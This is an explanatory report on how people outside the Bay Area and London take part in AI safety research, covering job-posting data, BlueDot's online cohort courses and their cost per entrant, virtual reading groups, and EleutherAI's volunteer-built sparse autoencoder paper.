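# Remote work and geographically distributed participation in AI safety research

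## What remote participation is and how it is judged

AI safety research is the search for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially harm their makers did not intend. Most of it is empirical, with researchers running experiments on current models to look for dangerous behaviour and try out remedies. A smaller part is theoretical, closer to mathematics, and studies the properties future systems would need to be safe. Most of the paid jobs are in or near the San Francisco Bay Area and London, but people also take up the work from elsewhere through online courses, forums, grants and projects run over video calls.

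### Where the work happens

Safety researchers work for AI companies, nonprofits, universities and governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, have their own safety teams. Among the nonprofits, METR assesses whether new models could pose catastrophic risks, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of a model that may be unsafe. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments entered the field late. The UK launched its AI Security Institute in 2023, which now tests models that companies submit voluntarily before wide release, according to Mediafax's *Silicon Valley are un nou rival*, a Romanian summary of a July 2026 *Nature* article.

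Which of these types of employer posts the most jobs depends on who classifies the postings. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analyzed postings from March 2023 to March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The analysis counted 645 postings at AI companies, 440 at nonprofits, 386 at public bodies and 229 at universities. The London-based AI Security Institute accounted for 215 of the public-body postings. More than half of all postings fell outside these groups because the sorting rules were simple and missed many small companies. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, which covers 2023 and 2024, finds the most postings at nonprofits. It notes, however, that a nonprofit like 80,000 Hours may be better at finding vacancies at other nonprofits.

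A hub is a city or district where many AI safety organisations, funders and researchers work near one another. The two main hubs are the Bay Area and London. A career guide, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, also mentions some openings near top universities in Oxford, New York, Boston and Pittsburgh. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best recent guide to the hubs' share of the field, lists 67 active technical organisations with the equivalent of about 604 full-time staff. The teams at the AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31) and Google DeepMind (30), all with head offices in London or the Bay Area, make up a quarter of that total. The hubs' full share is larger, because many smaller groups are also based there. In an older tally of the 80,000 Hours job board, from *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, 77 of 112 roles were in San Francisco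 or London.

Organisations keep spending money in both London and San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, described Anthropic and OpenAI expanding in London as American AI companies took record amounts of office space, with some harm to local start-ups. *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Mint, puts the AI Security Institute's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10 million. The institute chose San Francisco for its first overseas base in 2024, BusinessCloud reported.

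Remote participation means contributing to AI safety research while living outside a hub, mainly through online contact. A researcher who works from home in Berkeley and has dinner with colleagues twice a week is not remote in this sense, but someone who works in a busy university department in Nairobi may well be.

Nobody has a good count of such people, because headcounts of the field are compiled by organisation. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI made roughly this complaint in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, pointing out that many people do safety work in places that are not labelled as AI safety organisations. The list includes a few individuals, such as Stephen Byrnes, who appears as an organisation with a staff of one, but this approach won't find everybody. A contractor who spent several weeks of spring 2026 mapping the field for a training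 programme described a related problem in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes*. People with posts at several organisations can be counted more than once, and the contractor was not counted at all.

### From mailing lists to remote programmes

People were writing about AI safety before there were jobs in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the field's oldest organisation, in 2000, and for years much of the discussion took place on mailing lists such as SL4 and then on blogs. The public forum LessWrong followed in 2009, and the more selective AI Alignment Forum in 2018. Such writing has long drawn people into the field from a distance. Many of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to join, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

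Two datasets date the rapid growth of AI safety differently. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a timeline of events in the field, lists almost nothing until 2012 or 2013 and then a surge from 2015 to 2017, when the first technical research directions appeared. The timeline reflects what its compilers collected, and they warn against treating it as a measure of the volume of work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, staff numbers grow slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards. From 2022 to 2025, its estimate for technical work rose from about 300 full-time equivalents to about 600, and its estimate for policy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. The two datasets are consistent if ideas spread before organizations hired many people. This matters for remote participants because they can follow ideas from anywhere with an internet connection, but paid jobs are usually tied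 to an office.

During the pandemic of 2020 and 2021, courses, talks and reading groups moved to video calls, and many stayed there. EleutherAI, a research group that began in 2020 as volunteers on a chat server, showed that people who had never met could train and study language models together. The online courses in AI safety fundamentals, which many newcomers now take first, date from the same period. Apart Research, founded in 2022, organised short research contests that teams could join online. In-person places became very hard to get. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and Transformer put its admission rate close to Harvard's. By 2026 a newcomer could go from a course to a supervised project and then to a grant without leaving home, which was barely possible ten years earlier.

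### Four situations that look alike from outside

"Working remotely on AI safety" can describe people with very little in common.

Newcomers learning online read, do exercises and may join a cohort course, in which small groups read the same material and meet on a schedule with a facilitator. Nobody expects them to produce research, and they are usually unpaid. Finding out that the work doesn't suit them may also be a good outcome.

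A fellow on a remote project researches a question with a mentor for a fixed period, typically a few months. The fellow leaves with work to show and, with luck, someone senior who can vouch for it. The arrangement then ends, whether or not the fellow has anything to go on to.

An independent researcher does research without an employer, usually funded by grants or savings. They have no manager to set their tasks and no colleague whose job includes reading their drafts. Being independent is different from being remote, though people often confuse the two. Many independent researchers live in Berkeley because the company of other researchers there makes up for not having an employer.

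Employees of an organisation with scattered staff may live as far from a hub as any of these people, but they have a salary, a manager and colleagues who are obliged to answer messages. They have often proved themselves before being hired, sometimes in an office at a hub.

Mixing these people up leads to bad inferences. If an engineer works remotely with success after five years in London, that is no evidence that a beginner could skip the five years. Drop-out rates on a free course are also weak evidence about grant holders, who have a stronger reason to finish.

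### From first reading to paid research

Anyone with time and a decent internet connection can take the early steps. The 80,000 Hours guide starts with Python, followed by calculus, linear algebra and probability, then the basics of deep learning, and then the safety literature, with free material for nearly all of it.

The next step is to produce evidence of skill. In empirical research, a common exercise is to reproduce published results. Google DeepMind's safety team once said that, as a rough test, a research engineer should be able to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. For theoretical research, the 80,000 Hours guide suggests spending 10 to 100 hours reading about a problem and about as long trying to come up with something new. People can do all of this anywhere, but it is hard to know whether one is doing it well. Many of the people 80,000 Hours advises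 try to learn alone and find it hard because they lack structure and mentorship. It recommends that anyone about to spend more than 100 hours on replications first ask somebody whether those are the right papers.

After that, a would-be researcher needs supervised research experience, which a remote fellowship can provide wherever they live. A doctorate, which the vast majority of research leads have, takes four to six years and usually ties the student to one city, though not necessarily a hub. Internships at the big companies are usually less flexible about location.

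Distance begins to matter when people look for their first lasting job. Most of the AI roles on the 80,000 Hours board in 2023 and 2024 were for people with one to nine years of experience, so a course alone seldom leads directly to a job. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS and found that organisations were short of senior people who could supervise juniors. They therefore hired people who needed little supervision, and the evidence they trusted most was having worked with the candidate directly or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. Credentials, interviews and even publications counted for less. These are impressions from a small sample, and MATS runs a fellowship, so it has some interest in finding that fellowships matter. But the account fits what Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer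 about vetting applicants for his new team. He said that someone he already knows is easy to assess, whereas a stranger who applies is "literally a random person from the internet".

A remote candidate can still become known, since a mentor can judge somebody's work over six months of video calls. But some jobs are out of reach for people outside the leading AI companies. Teichman's interviewees said that fitting safety methods into these companies' products can't be studied elsewhere, and the companies fill most of those posts with their own engineers. For research posts, the 80,000 Hours guide says remote work is increasingly possible at many labs, but it gives no number. The guide also says that exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields have made the whole transition in under a year, but that others may need several.

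### Career and influence

Whether remote participation works depends on what one hopes to get from it. Two standards are useful for judging it, and it can work for someone by one standard but not the other.

In this report, a career means paid research work that lasts, which excludes a three-month fellowship or a year of research funded from savings. Published figures rarely match this definition. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on making AI systems follow human intentions or on keeping them under control, and another 29% were doing such research independently. Not all of this combined 78% necessarily had careers, because the first group includes interns and the second can include both researchers with two years of funding and those about to run out of money. If none of the alumni who didn't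 reply had stayed in the field, the 78% would fall to about 36% of all alumni.

Influence means citations, adoption by others (of a method, a dataset or an idea) and effects on what organisations do. A person can have a great deal of influence without being paid for the work, and years on a salary do not guarantee any. Citations are the easiest part to count, but they are unreliable in this field. Some researchers publish first or only on LessWrong, where academics may never look, and Adam Gleave, the founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before they appear at a conference. A former OpenAI employee described to the same publication a review process at the company so heavy that it affected which projects people took on. Work that persuades a company to change a safety test may leave no public record, and the people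 who are able to do such work are mostly at the hubs, so a comparison by citations alone will miss that part of their influence.

Even a perfect measure of careers and influence would not show what caused them. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a fellowship's alumni find jobs, measuring its effect requires knowing how many would have found jobs anyway. Alumni in the MATS survey reported that the programme had made them more likely to apply for the jobs they pursued. This is useful evidence, but it relies on their own guesses about what they would have done without the programme.

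A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joined them, not from what happened after they joined. Choir members sing better than their neighbours. Rehearsals help, but most people who join choirs could already sing. Likewise, the alumni of a programme that rejects nearly all its applicants would probably have done well even if they had spent the summer on something else.

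Selection makes it particularly hard to compare hubs with everywhere else. Many people move to Berkeley or London because somebody there has already offered them a job, so a large share of the researchers at a hub had succeeded before they arrived. Selection can also make distance look like less of a disadvantage than it is for a beginner, because remote researchers include professors with secure posts in other countries and well-known researchers who made the necessary friends at a hub and then went home. Both have little reason to move.

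## Online cohort courses as a way into the field

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Some members had followed the subject for years, while others weren't sure whether they needed to know machine learning to attend. Newcomers tended to stop coming, and the experienced members didn't learn much. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher, offered to write a curriculum that would take people through the subject in order. EA Cambridge, a group in the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good), built an online course around it and tested it on ten leaders of local groups in early 2021. The organisers founded a nonprofit, BlueDot Impact, in 2022, and its courses still follow much the same plan.

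### How a cohort course works

Applicants to a cohort course give a plan on the application form, and those accepted get a start date, whereas someone reading alone can put off deciding what the reading is for. The 2021 form had loose questions, such as what the applicant would like to learn about AI safety, and the organisers later thought they had probably turned away good candidates for giving short answers. By March 2024 BlueDot had over a thousand applications to read for its alignment course, an introduction to technical safety research. An AI system scored the answers against written criteria, but a member of staff still made each decision (Jones, 2024, *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*).

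The organisers then group people by background and availability. They match by background to avoid repeating what went wrong in the Cambridge group. In 2021 the organisers ranked participants by their knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skills and career stage, split the ranking into batches of 15, and looked for three weekly times that would suit three groups of five. Time zones made this hard. The scheduling tool showed people in India only one hour of the day, so an organiser had to enter their availability by hand. BlueDot has since written its own software, which also lets people switch groups when their plans change. Participants asked to switch 1,052 times in the March 2024 round, and staff had to arrange 15% of these moves themselves.

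Each week participants read set texts for two or three hours. Someone studying alone can find the same texts for free but has little way of telling which ones matter. One 2021 participant guessed that, without the course, they would have spent another year or two reading the occasional technical paper with less idea of what to read first. BlueDot's materials are still public, but Ang (2026) says in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* that applicants are really applying for access to a community of more than 8,000 people.

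The group then discusses the reading on a video call with a facilitator. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports that participants told BlueDot these calls helped them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the reading. Some people on the 2021 course said that talking with others who took the risks seriously made the subject feel less like science fiction. Such conversations are hard to find in a town where nobody else is interested. About 83% of those who filled in the 2021 feedback form felt comfortable contributing. Others held back for reasons such as knowing less than their group or facing a language barrier.

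Many courses end with a project, usually done part-time over four weeks. A project gives newcomers a small piece of work to show a mentor or employer, which reading alone does not. *Projects*, AI Safety Fundamentals' page of the best student work from the courses, includes a seven-person project on the safety of several AI agents learning side by side. BlueDot also offered grants for small costs, typically about £200. One participant had assumed that running open models would cost thousands of pounds. After hearing of the grants, the participant worked out that it would cost about £10 and paid for it without one.

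Other providers use nearly the same sequence. The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* ran from July to October 2024. It had nine weeks of reading and discussion in groups of people with similar experience, then four weeks for a project.

Both providers' courses are free, so the main commitment for participants is time. BlueDot considered charging but dropped the idea after asking people what they would pay. Their maximums ranged from $85 to $2,000, and several promising applicants, especially students and civil servants, said the cost would keep them out.

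### The 2021 course

The organisers report both 268 and 258 applications for the first open round, held in the summer of 2021. They accepted 168 people, who met for 90 minutes a week over seven weeks with 28 facilitators. About 120 participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Only 83 people, about half of those accepted, had filled in the feedback form by mid-November. People who enjoyed the course were probably more likely to fill it in.

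On that form, participants put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% on average, up from a recalled 57.5% before the course. The organisers asked for both numbers at the end because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their commitment when they apply. This is sensible, but people who have just enjoyed a course may underestimate how keen they were before it. The starting figure is also high. Many participants already thought they would probably go into the field, so the course doesn't explain that earlier interest.

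The weekly groups coped with distance better than the rest of the programme. Talks by researchers drew about 30 people each, and participants who missed them mainly cited time zones and late notice. Two social events drew about ten people each, although many participants said new connections were a large part of what they got from the course. A few of the weekly groups eventually had no one attending. Rescheduling was especially hard for groups whose members lived in very different time zones.

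### What the 2022 course cost for each person who entered the field

The 2022 round has much better outcome data. The organisers received 450 applications, made 342 offers and put the cost at £440 per student. From the application forms, they judged that 18 people (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they surveyed the alumni, searched their LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and counted 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time. That is 36% of the 342, though the organisers report 37%.

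The course cost about £150,500, or £440 for each of 342 people. That is about £1,430 for each of the 105 additional people in the field. But the organisers credit the course with bringing in only about 20 of them, which raises the cost to about £7,500 each.

The two answers differ because 85 of the 105 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had either intended to do something else or made no career plans. The organisers believe the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them. That may well be true, but it is largely a claim about speed, and the organisers do not estimate how many months the course saved.

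Even £7,500 is a rough figure. The organisers wrote that "most" of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, then counted all 20 in their conclusion. If the true number were 11, the cost would be about £13,700 each. But some of the 85 might have given up without the course, which would bring the cost per person below £7,500. The total also assumes that everyone who received an offer enrolled, and it leaves out the participants' own time.

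The before-and-after count has another weakness. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical safety staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so employers were hiring many new people, whether or not they had taken a course.

### What a comparison group would add

The organisers turned down 108 applicants in 2022. Looking them up two years later, in the same way as the alumni, would have given some idea of how many people enter the field without the course. Of the 324 people with offers who weren't already in the field, 105 (32%) entered it, but nobody knows how many would have done so anyway. If 10% of the 324 would have, the course would account for about 73 entrants, at £2,100 each. If 25% would have, it would account for about 24, at £6,300 each.

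Comparing participants with rejected applicants would make the course look more effective than it is if the organisers had turned down the weaker candidates. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) recommends a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. Selectors can't reliably tell these two groups apart, so a later difference between them is more likely to come from the programme. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked at 17 training programmes, including BlueDot, and found that none had published a comparison group.

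BlueDot's own data suggest that the design would suit its courses. Jones (2024) reports in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 14% of participants with the top application rating submitted a high-quality project in the March 2024 round, compared with 12% of the others. The top-rated participants were also no more likely to attend. If scores predict so little among those admitted, people just above the admission cutoff are probably much like those just below it. Thomas-Walters points out that most fellowships are too small to run such a study alone and would have to pool their data, but a course with a thousand applicants might be large enough.

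Rejected applicants can still study the public curriculum, apply again or join a local version of the course. BlueDot Impact estimates in *Who we are* that over 100 local groups use its curricula. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would therefore measure what a place on BlueDot's own course adds to these options, but would miss the value of having a curriculum at all.

Commenters on the audit also objected that a few outstanding people may produce most of a programme's benefit, and that these people are never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to have entered the field on their own. This reply is more convincing for a student in Berkeley than for an equally talented student who has never met anyone in the field.

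Rejected applicants would make a useful comparison group for estimating a course's counterfactual effect because, like the people accepted, they were already interested when they applied. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the courses at BlueDot, wrote in 2024 that people running a course can never know this effect, because participants are already interested when they take it. He is right about their interest, since about 60% of the people BlueDot accepted in March 2024 had come on somebody's recommendation, many of them through effective altruism contacts or 80,000 Hours.

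### Attendance and project completion

BlueDot didn't track attendance properly until 2023. The later figures, from Jones's reviews of the alignment course, show fairly steady attendance and a sharp rise in finished projects.

| Round | Attended session 8 | Submitted a project | Submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | not tracked | 17% | not given |
| March 2024 | 71% | 36% | 15% |
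| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 28% |

The 71% for March 2024 is attendance at one late session, a different measure from the 2021 figure, which was also 71%. In the March round, 93% of confirmed participants attended the first meeting, so most of the decline in attendance was gradual. Jones thinks attendance fell in June because the course was a week longer.

Jones attributes the June round's project results to several changes. Participants stayed with their existing group instead of joining a new one, set goals at each meeting, and had templates for the proposal and the write-up. These changes would plausibly help people who were otherwise working alone. But BlueDot had also changed its application form and advertising, so the June participants may have been different from earlier ones. It also recruited outside judges more formally for the first time, and they may have marked more generously.

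Attendance and project quality vary widely by career stage. In March 2024, working professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, undergraduates 5.9 and school pupils 4.5. PhD students were the most likely to produce a high-quality project (27%), while postdocs and professors were the least likely (6%), perhaps because they had less free time.

Jones writes that participants learned the main ideas very well, but that most improved only from "poor" to "okay" at telling good research questions from bad ones.

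The closest thing to data on where participants live also comes from March 2024. Jones identified strong participants by their application, their project or a facilitator's commendation. Of those whose country BlueDot knew, 94% came from countries with a GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of other participants. Jones suggests that people in richer countries may have had better schooling, more time and money for a project, or a better internet connection. BlueDot decided not to use country in admissions, partly because it seemed unfair. These figures don't show how many participants lived far from a hub, since a student in London and one in Lisbon both count as coming from a rich country.

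### BlueDot's size and its claims about jobs

BlueDot has grown quickly. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and a total of more than 10,000 by 2026. It also lists a staff of 20 and $71 million raised. *Who we are*, which sets out plans for 2024, gives a figure of more than 2,000 graduates of the AI safety courses since 2022, but the yearly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1,300. "Trained", "graduated" and "taken a course" may also mean different things, since a third of the June 2024 participants were missing from session 8.

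The courses have become shorter and more frequent. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the usual starting point, takes 25 hours over either five days or five weeks. Each day or week, participants read and write for three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour video call. People who can code may go on to a separate 30-hour project course with weekly mentoring, according to BlueDot's summary of its courses. BlueDot is also investing in meeting in person. It moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, and its *Context Week* brought 24 people to Berkeley for four days that August and September.

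BlueDot Impact states on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It doesn't define an impactful role there or give the number of people counted, and Thomas-Walters found no method behind the figure either. If "graduates" means people who finish, the share of starters must be lower, and would be about 17% with attendance like that of June 2024. The figure might also include people who already worked in the field and changed jobs.

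If 25% of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni did "impactful" work, that would be 2,500 people. Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, puts the number of people working full-time on making AI go well at "something like two to three thousand". BlueDot's alumni are very unlikely to make up nearly the whole field, so either the 25% applies only to some recent courses, or "impactful" covers much besides full-time AI safety work, such as jobs in biosecurity or government.

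BlueDot may have better evidence that it hasn't published. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in reply to the audit that Coefficient Giving, a large funder in the field, had studied MATS in detail internally, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. But someone deciding whether to spend 25 hours on a course can't read those studies.

### More entrants than posts

There may not be enough jobs for everyone the courses bring in. The organisers of the 2021 course expected this and planned to tell participants that openings were limited. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Zurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the 1,100 or so full-time equivalents that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted in the whole field a year earlier. Someone who has only taken a course will often be competing with these fellows.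 Even a graduate who gets a job adds nothing to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. Data on how long vacancies stay open, or how often employers readvertise them, would help show how serious the problem is, but Thomas-Walters has found no public study of the question.

BlueDot Impact replies that the field is far too small. In its plans for a "startup studio", it estimated that about 2,000 people work in the field full-time and argued that the field needs 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. It advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs, and it offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people changing careers or starting projects.

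BlueDot thinks the world needs 100,000 people in the field, and someone would have to pay them. Growing fiftyfold in five years would mean more than doubling every year, whereas the number of technical staff took about three years to double. Grants can create some of the jobs needed, but not on this scale. The $12.6 million BlueDot has awarded so far would cover 126 people at $100,000 each.

BlueDot has a better case for experienced people. Employers told MATS in 2025 that they were short of senior staff, and BlueDot lists experts in policy, security, operations and engineering first among the intended participants in its main course. A 25-hour course might be enough to bring in a security engineer with ten years' experience who had never considered AI safety, though it won't turn a beginner into a senior researcher. BlueDot could show how often this happens by publishing outcomes for professionals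 and students separately.

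## Virtual reading groups and open research communities

A cohort course ends after a few weeks or months. Participants who want to keep reading with others can then join a standing reading group, which meets as long as someone is willing to host it and usually takes anyone who turns up. They can also volunteer in an open research community, where strangers plan and run projects in public chat channels. Both are free and open to people the courses turned away.

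### How a reading group keeps going

The AISafety.com Reading Group has met online since at least January 2017, when its host, Søren Elverlin, advertised it in the LessWrong post *AI Safety Reading Group*. The format has hardly changed. According to the autumn 2025 notice for *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327*, members start with small talk and introductions, and the host then summarises a text for about half an hour. The group discusses it and chooses a text for the following week. Elverlin puts the summaries on YouTube, and members arrange most other things on Discord.

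The summary lets people join without reading anything first, which helps anyone with a full-time job. But someone who knows a paper only from the presenter's slides will find it hard to notice what the presenter left out. A different *AI Safety Reading Group*, advertised on Meetup, meets every two weeks, expects everyone to read beforehand, and announces papers at least a week or two ahead. Long texts are a problem for groups that rely on preparation. The organiser of a group on mechanism design (the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour) set a very long one for the first meeting, when people had the most time to read. The organiser writes in *Mechanism Design for AI Safety Reading Group Curriculum* that a shorter companion paper wasn't worth including.

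Some groups invite a text's author to the session. By 2019 Elverlin's guests had included Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Eric Drexler, well-known researchers whom most people outside the hubs would have had little chance to question. Drexler asked Elverlin not to post a recording. Someone who had missed the session asked in the comments on Elverlin's 2019 announcement what Drexler had said, and another member wrote up two answers from memory. Recordings help people in distant time zones, but some speakers may talk more freely without them.

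The group held its 328th meeting in autumn 2025, having averaged about two meetings every three weeks over nearly nine years. For that session, Elverlin prepared a presentation with a member who disagreed with him about a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It is unclear whether the group still meets. In August 2026, its page on the Effective Altruism Forum listed no upcoming events, but it still gave instructions for joining by Skype, which the group had already stopped using, so the page may be out of date.

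Elverlin's group has relied on one host for most of its work. The AI Safety Evals Reading Group, which studies ways of testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, shares the work more widely. BlueDot Impact sponsors the group but doesn't run it. Each week someone presents a paper for up to 20 minutes, followed by 40 minutes of discussion, according to *AI Safety Evals*, BlueDot's invitation to one of the meetings. Anyone can sign up to present, so newcomers can take on a small piece of work in front of others.

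The group's log lists 61 sessions from April 2025 to early August 2026. Five people led 27 of them, and another 27 people presented once each, about half of them on their own papers. The regular presenters change quickly. The three most frequent presenters from the first four months don't present after mid-April 2026, though they may still attend. Newcomers can also take on responsibility quickly. Nange Sam first presented in July 2026, and the BlueDot Evals Reading Group page with the schedule for late October lists Sam as co-host.

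### Mixed levels of knowledge

The Cambridge discussion group that led to the first cohort course tended to lose newcomers and taught experienced members little, because both attended the same meetings. Even regular members had large gaps in their knowledge, because they had learned from whichever papers the group happened to pick. How much the experienced members got from a meeting depended on who else came.

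A summary at the start solves only part of this problem. Like Elverlin's group, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Club* opens with one for people who haven't read the week's paper. This helps people who were short of time, but a beginner may still not see why the paper matters or what its authors are arguing against.

Online groups can also specialise. Few cities have enough people for a weekly meeting on safety evaluations, but a group that recruits worldwide can fill one. A specialised group can also choose texts that build on one another. In February 2026 the evaluations group spent two weeks on sets of tasks that METR uses to test AI systems. Members then read METR's study of how long a task these systems can complete, in a session led by Nathan Witkin, who had written a critique of the study. People who attended all three weeks would have been much better prepared to judge the critique.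 A complete beginner would probably do better to take a course before joining a specialised group.

### Writing and feedback groups

Being in a writing group takes more work than being in a reading group. Members have to produce their own drafts, and if they skip a turn to comment, they leave another member with an unread draft instead of just missing a discussion, as they would in a reading group. This may be why standing online writing groups are hard to find in AI safety, while reading groups are common.

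AI-Plans, which keeps an online collection of alignment papers, advertised a ten-week group in its *Weekly AI Alignment Paper Reading Groups*. Members would meet on Discord for 90 minutes a week, vote on which papers to read, and finally turn their conclusions into a literature review with the help of language models. A joint review would give newcomers something to show an employer, but it could be hard to tell who had contributed what, and members would get little practice in writing if a language model produced most of the text.

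### Volunteering at EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an attempt to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Phang, Bradley and colleagues describe how the community worked two years later in *EleutherAI* (2022). Anyone could join its Discord server and read nearly every channel, and there was no formal membership. Members did most of their work in writing and seldom used video calls, so people on opposite sides of the world could follow the same discussion.

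Volunteers found projects by reading EleutherAI's channels. Someone with an idea, often prompted by a new paper, would usually run the first experiments alone and recruit others once there was enough interest. When the project had a clear plan, its members could ask for time on EleutherAI's shared computers. Companies including CoreWeave and Stability AI supported the community with money or computing. A project might also get its own public channel, where people who were only following the work could offer to help. Volunteers built GPT-NeoX-20B this way, which was the largest English language model available to the public when they released it. They also built the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training such models.

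Phang and colleagues don't give a rule for who becomes an author. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper has 17 authors and the earlier Pile paper has 12, with seven people on both. A core group evidently did much of the work, but ten of the 17 were not on the Pile paper.

Some of the volunteers lost interest, delivered late or never finished what they had promised. But Phang and colleagues say they also saw people with little background in computer science become core contributors or project leaders within weeks. They don't say how many did so, or how many people joined and drifted away, so a newcomer can't tell how likely this is. They also don't describe a route from volunteering to a paid job. EleutherAI has employed some staff since becoming a nonprofit in 2023, but most volunteers who need an income will have to look for a grant or an employer elsewhere.

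Working in public has other drawbacks. Someone can publish an idea from the chat without giving credit, and a well-funded laboratory may be able to carry it out faster. EleutherAI's members sometimes cited their own tweets to correct the record, but they accepted the risk as part of working openly. They also couldn't check every message for potentially dangerous information. Other large volunteer projects were more cautious. BigScience, for example, used an invitation-only Slack, and LAION did much of its research on a second, private server.

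### The sparse autoencoder paper

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) is one of the best-known safety papers to come partly out of EleutherAI's server. It addresses the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to understand. One possible reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

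Cunningham and colleagues looked for these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network. At each point in a text, part of the language model's internal state is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder converts x into a list of features, c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the original list as x̂ = Mᵀc. Training minimises

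‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second term grows with the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each state from only a few of them. α sets the balance between the two terms.

To test whether the features meant anything, the researchers had GPT-4 describe each one from passages that activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other passages. The predictions were generally better than those for neurons or for directions found by standard statistical methods, though the advantage nearly disappeared in the last layer. The features also missed some information, since replacing one layer's activity with a version rebuilt from the features raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40 (higher perplexity means worse text prediction).

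The researchers studied EleutherAI's Pythia models, which were trained on text from the Pile, and used computers that CoreWeave supplied through EleutherAI. Training a sparse autoencoder took less than an hour on one graphics card. According to their forum post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, the three main researchers spent four months on the work, and they invited others to join them in a public EleutherAI channel. Riggs and Ewart also published a list of open problems in *Sparse Autoencoders Future Work*, and a reader offered in the comments to help.

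Cunningham and colleagues don't say how much of their work they did remotely. Three of the five listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, but the group also had other ties and sources of support. MATS lists the paper as the work of one of its fellows, Hoagy Cunningham. Lee Sharkey was at Apollo Research, a safety organisation in London, and Logan Riggs Smith and Robert Huben had grants. The paper is therefore good evidence that a small team with modest funding can do important research through a public server, but weaker evidence of what unpaid volunteers can do without any connection to a hub.

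Readers of the forum post helped improve the paper. One listed seven related works that the paper hadn't cited, and an author replied that this suggested "a big hole in my knowledge". A later version cites three of the seven. The paper then appeared under the same title at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), with Huben moved from fourth author to first.

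The method would probably have spread without this team. Anthropic published very similar work in October 2023, a month after the first version of the paper. Huben (2023), in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, writes that both teams followed an earlier online report by Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. One commenter concluded that no single team was critical. Having both results was still useful because they covered different ground. Anthropic trained on 8 billion data points but studied a model with one layer. Cunningham and colleagues used at most about 50 million data points but showed that the method also worked on models with many layers.

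Larger organisations soon took the method much further. A team at OpenAI led by Leo Gao, who had co-written EleutherAI's 2022 account, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) could survey 138 studies.

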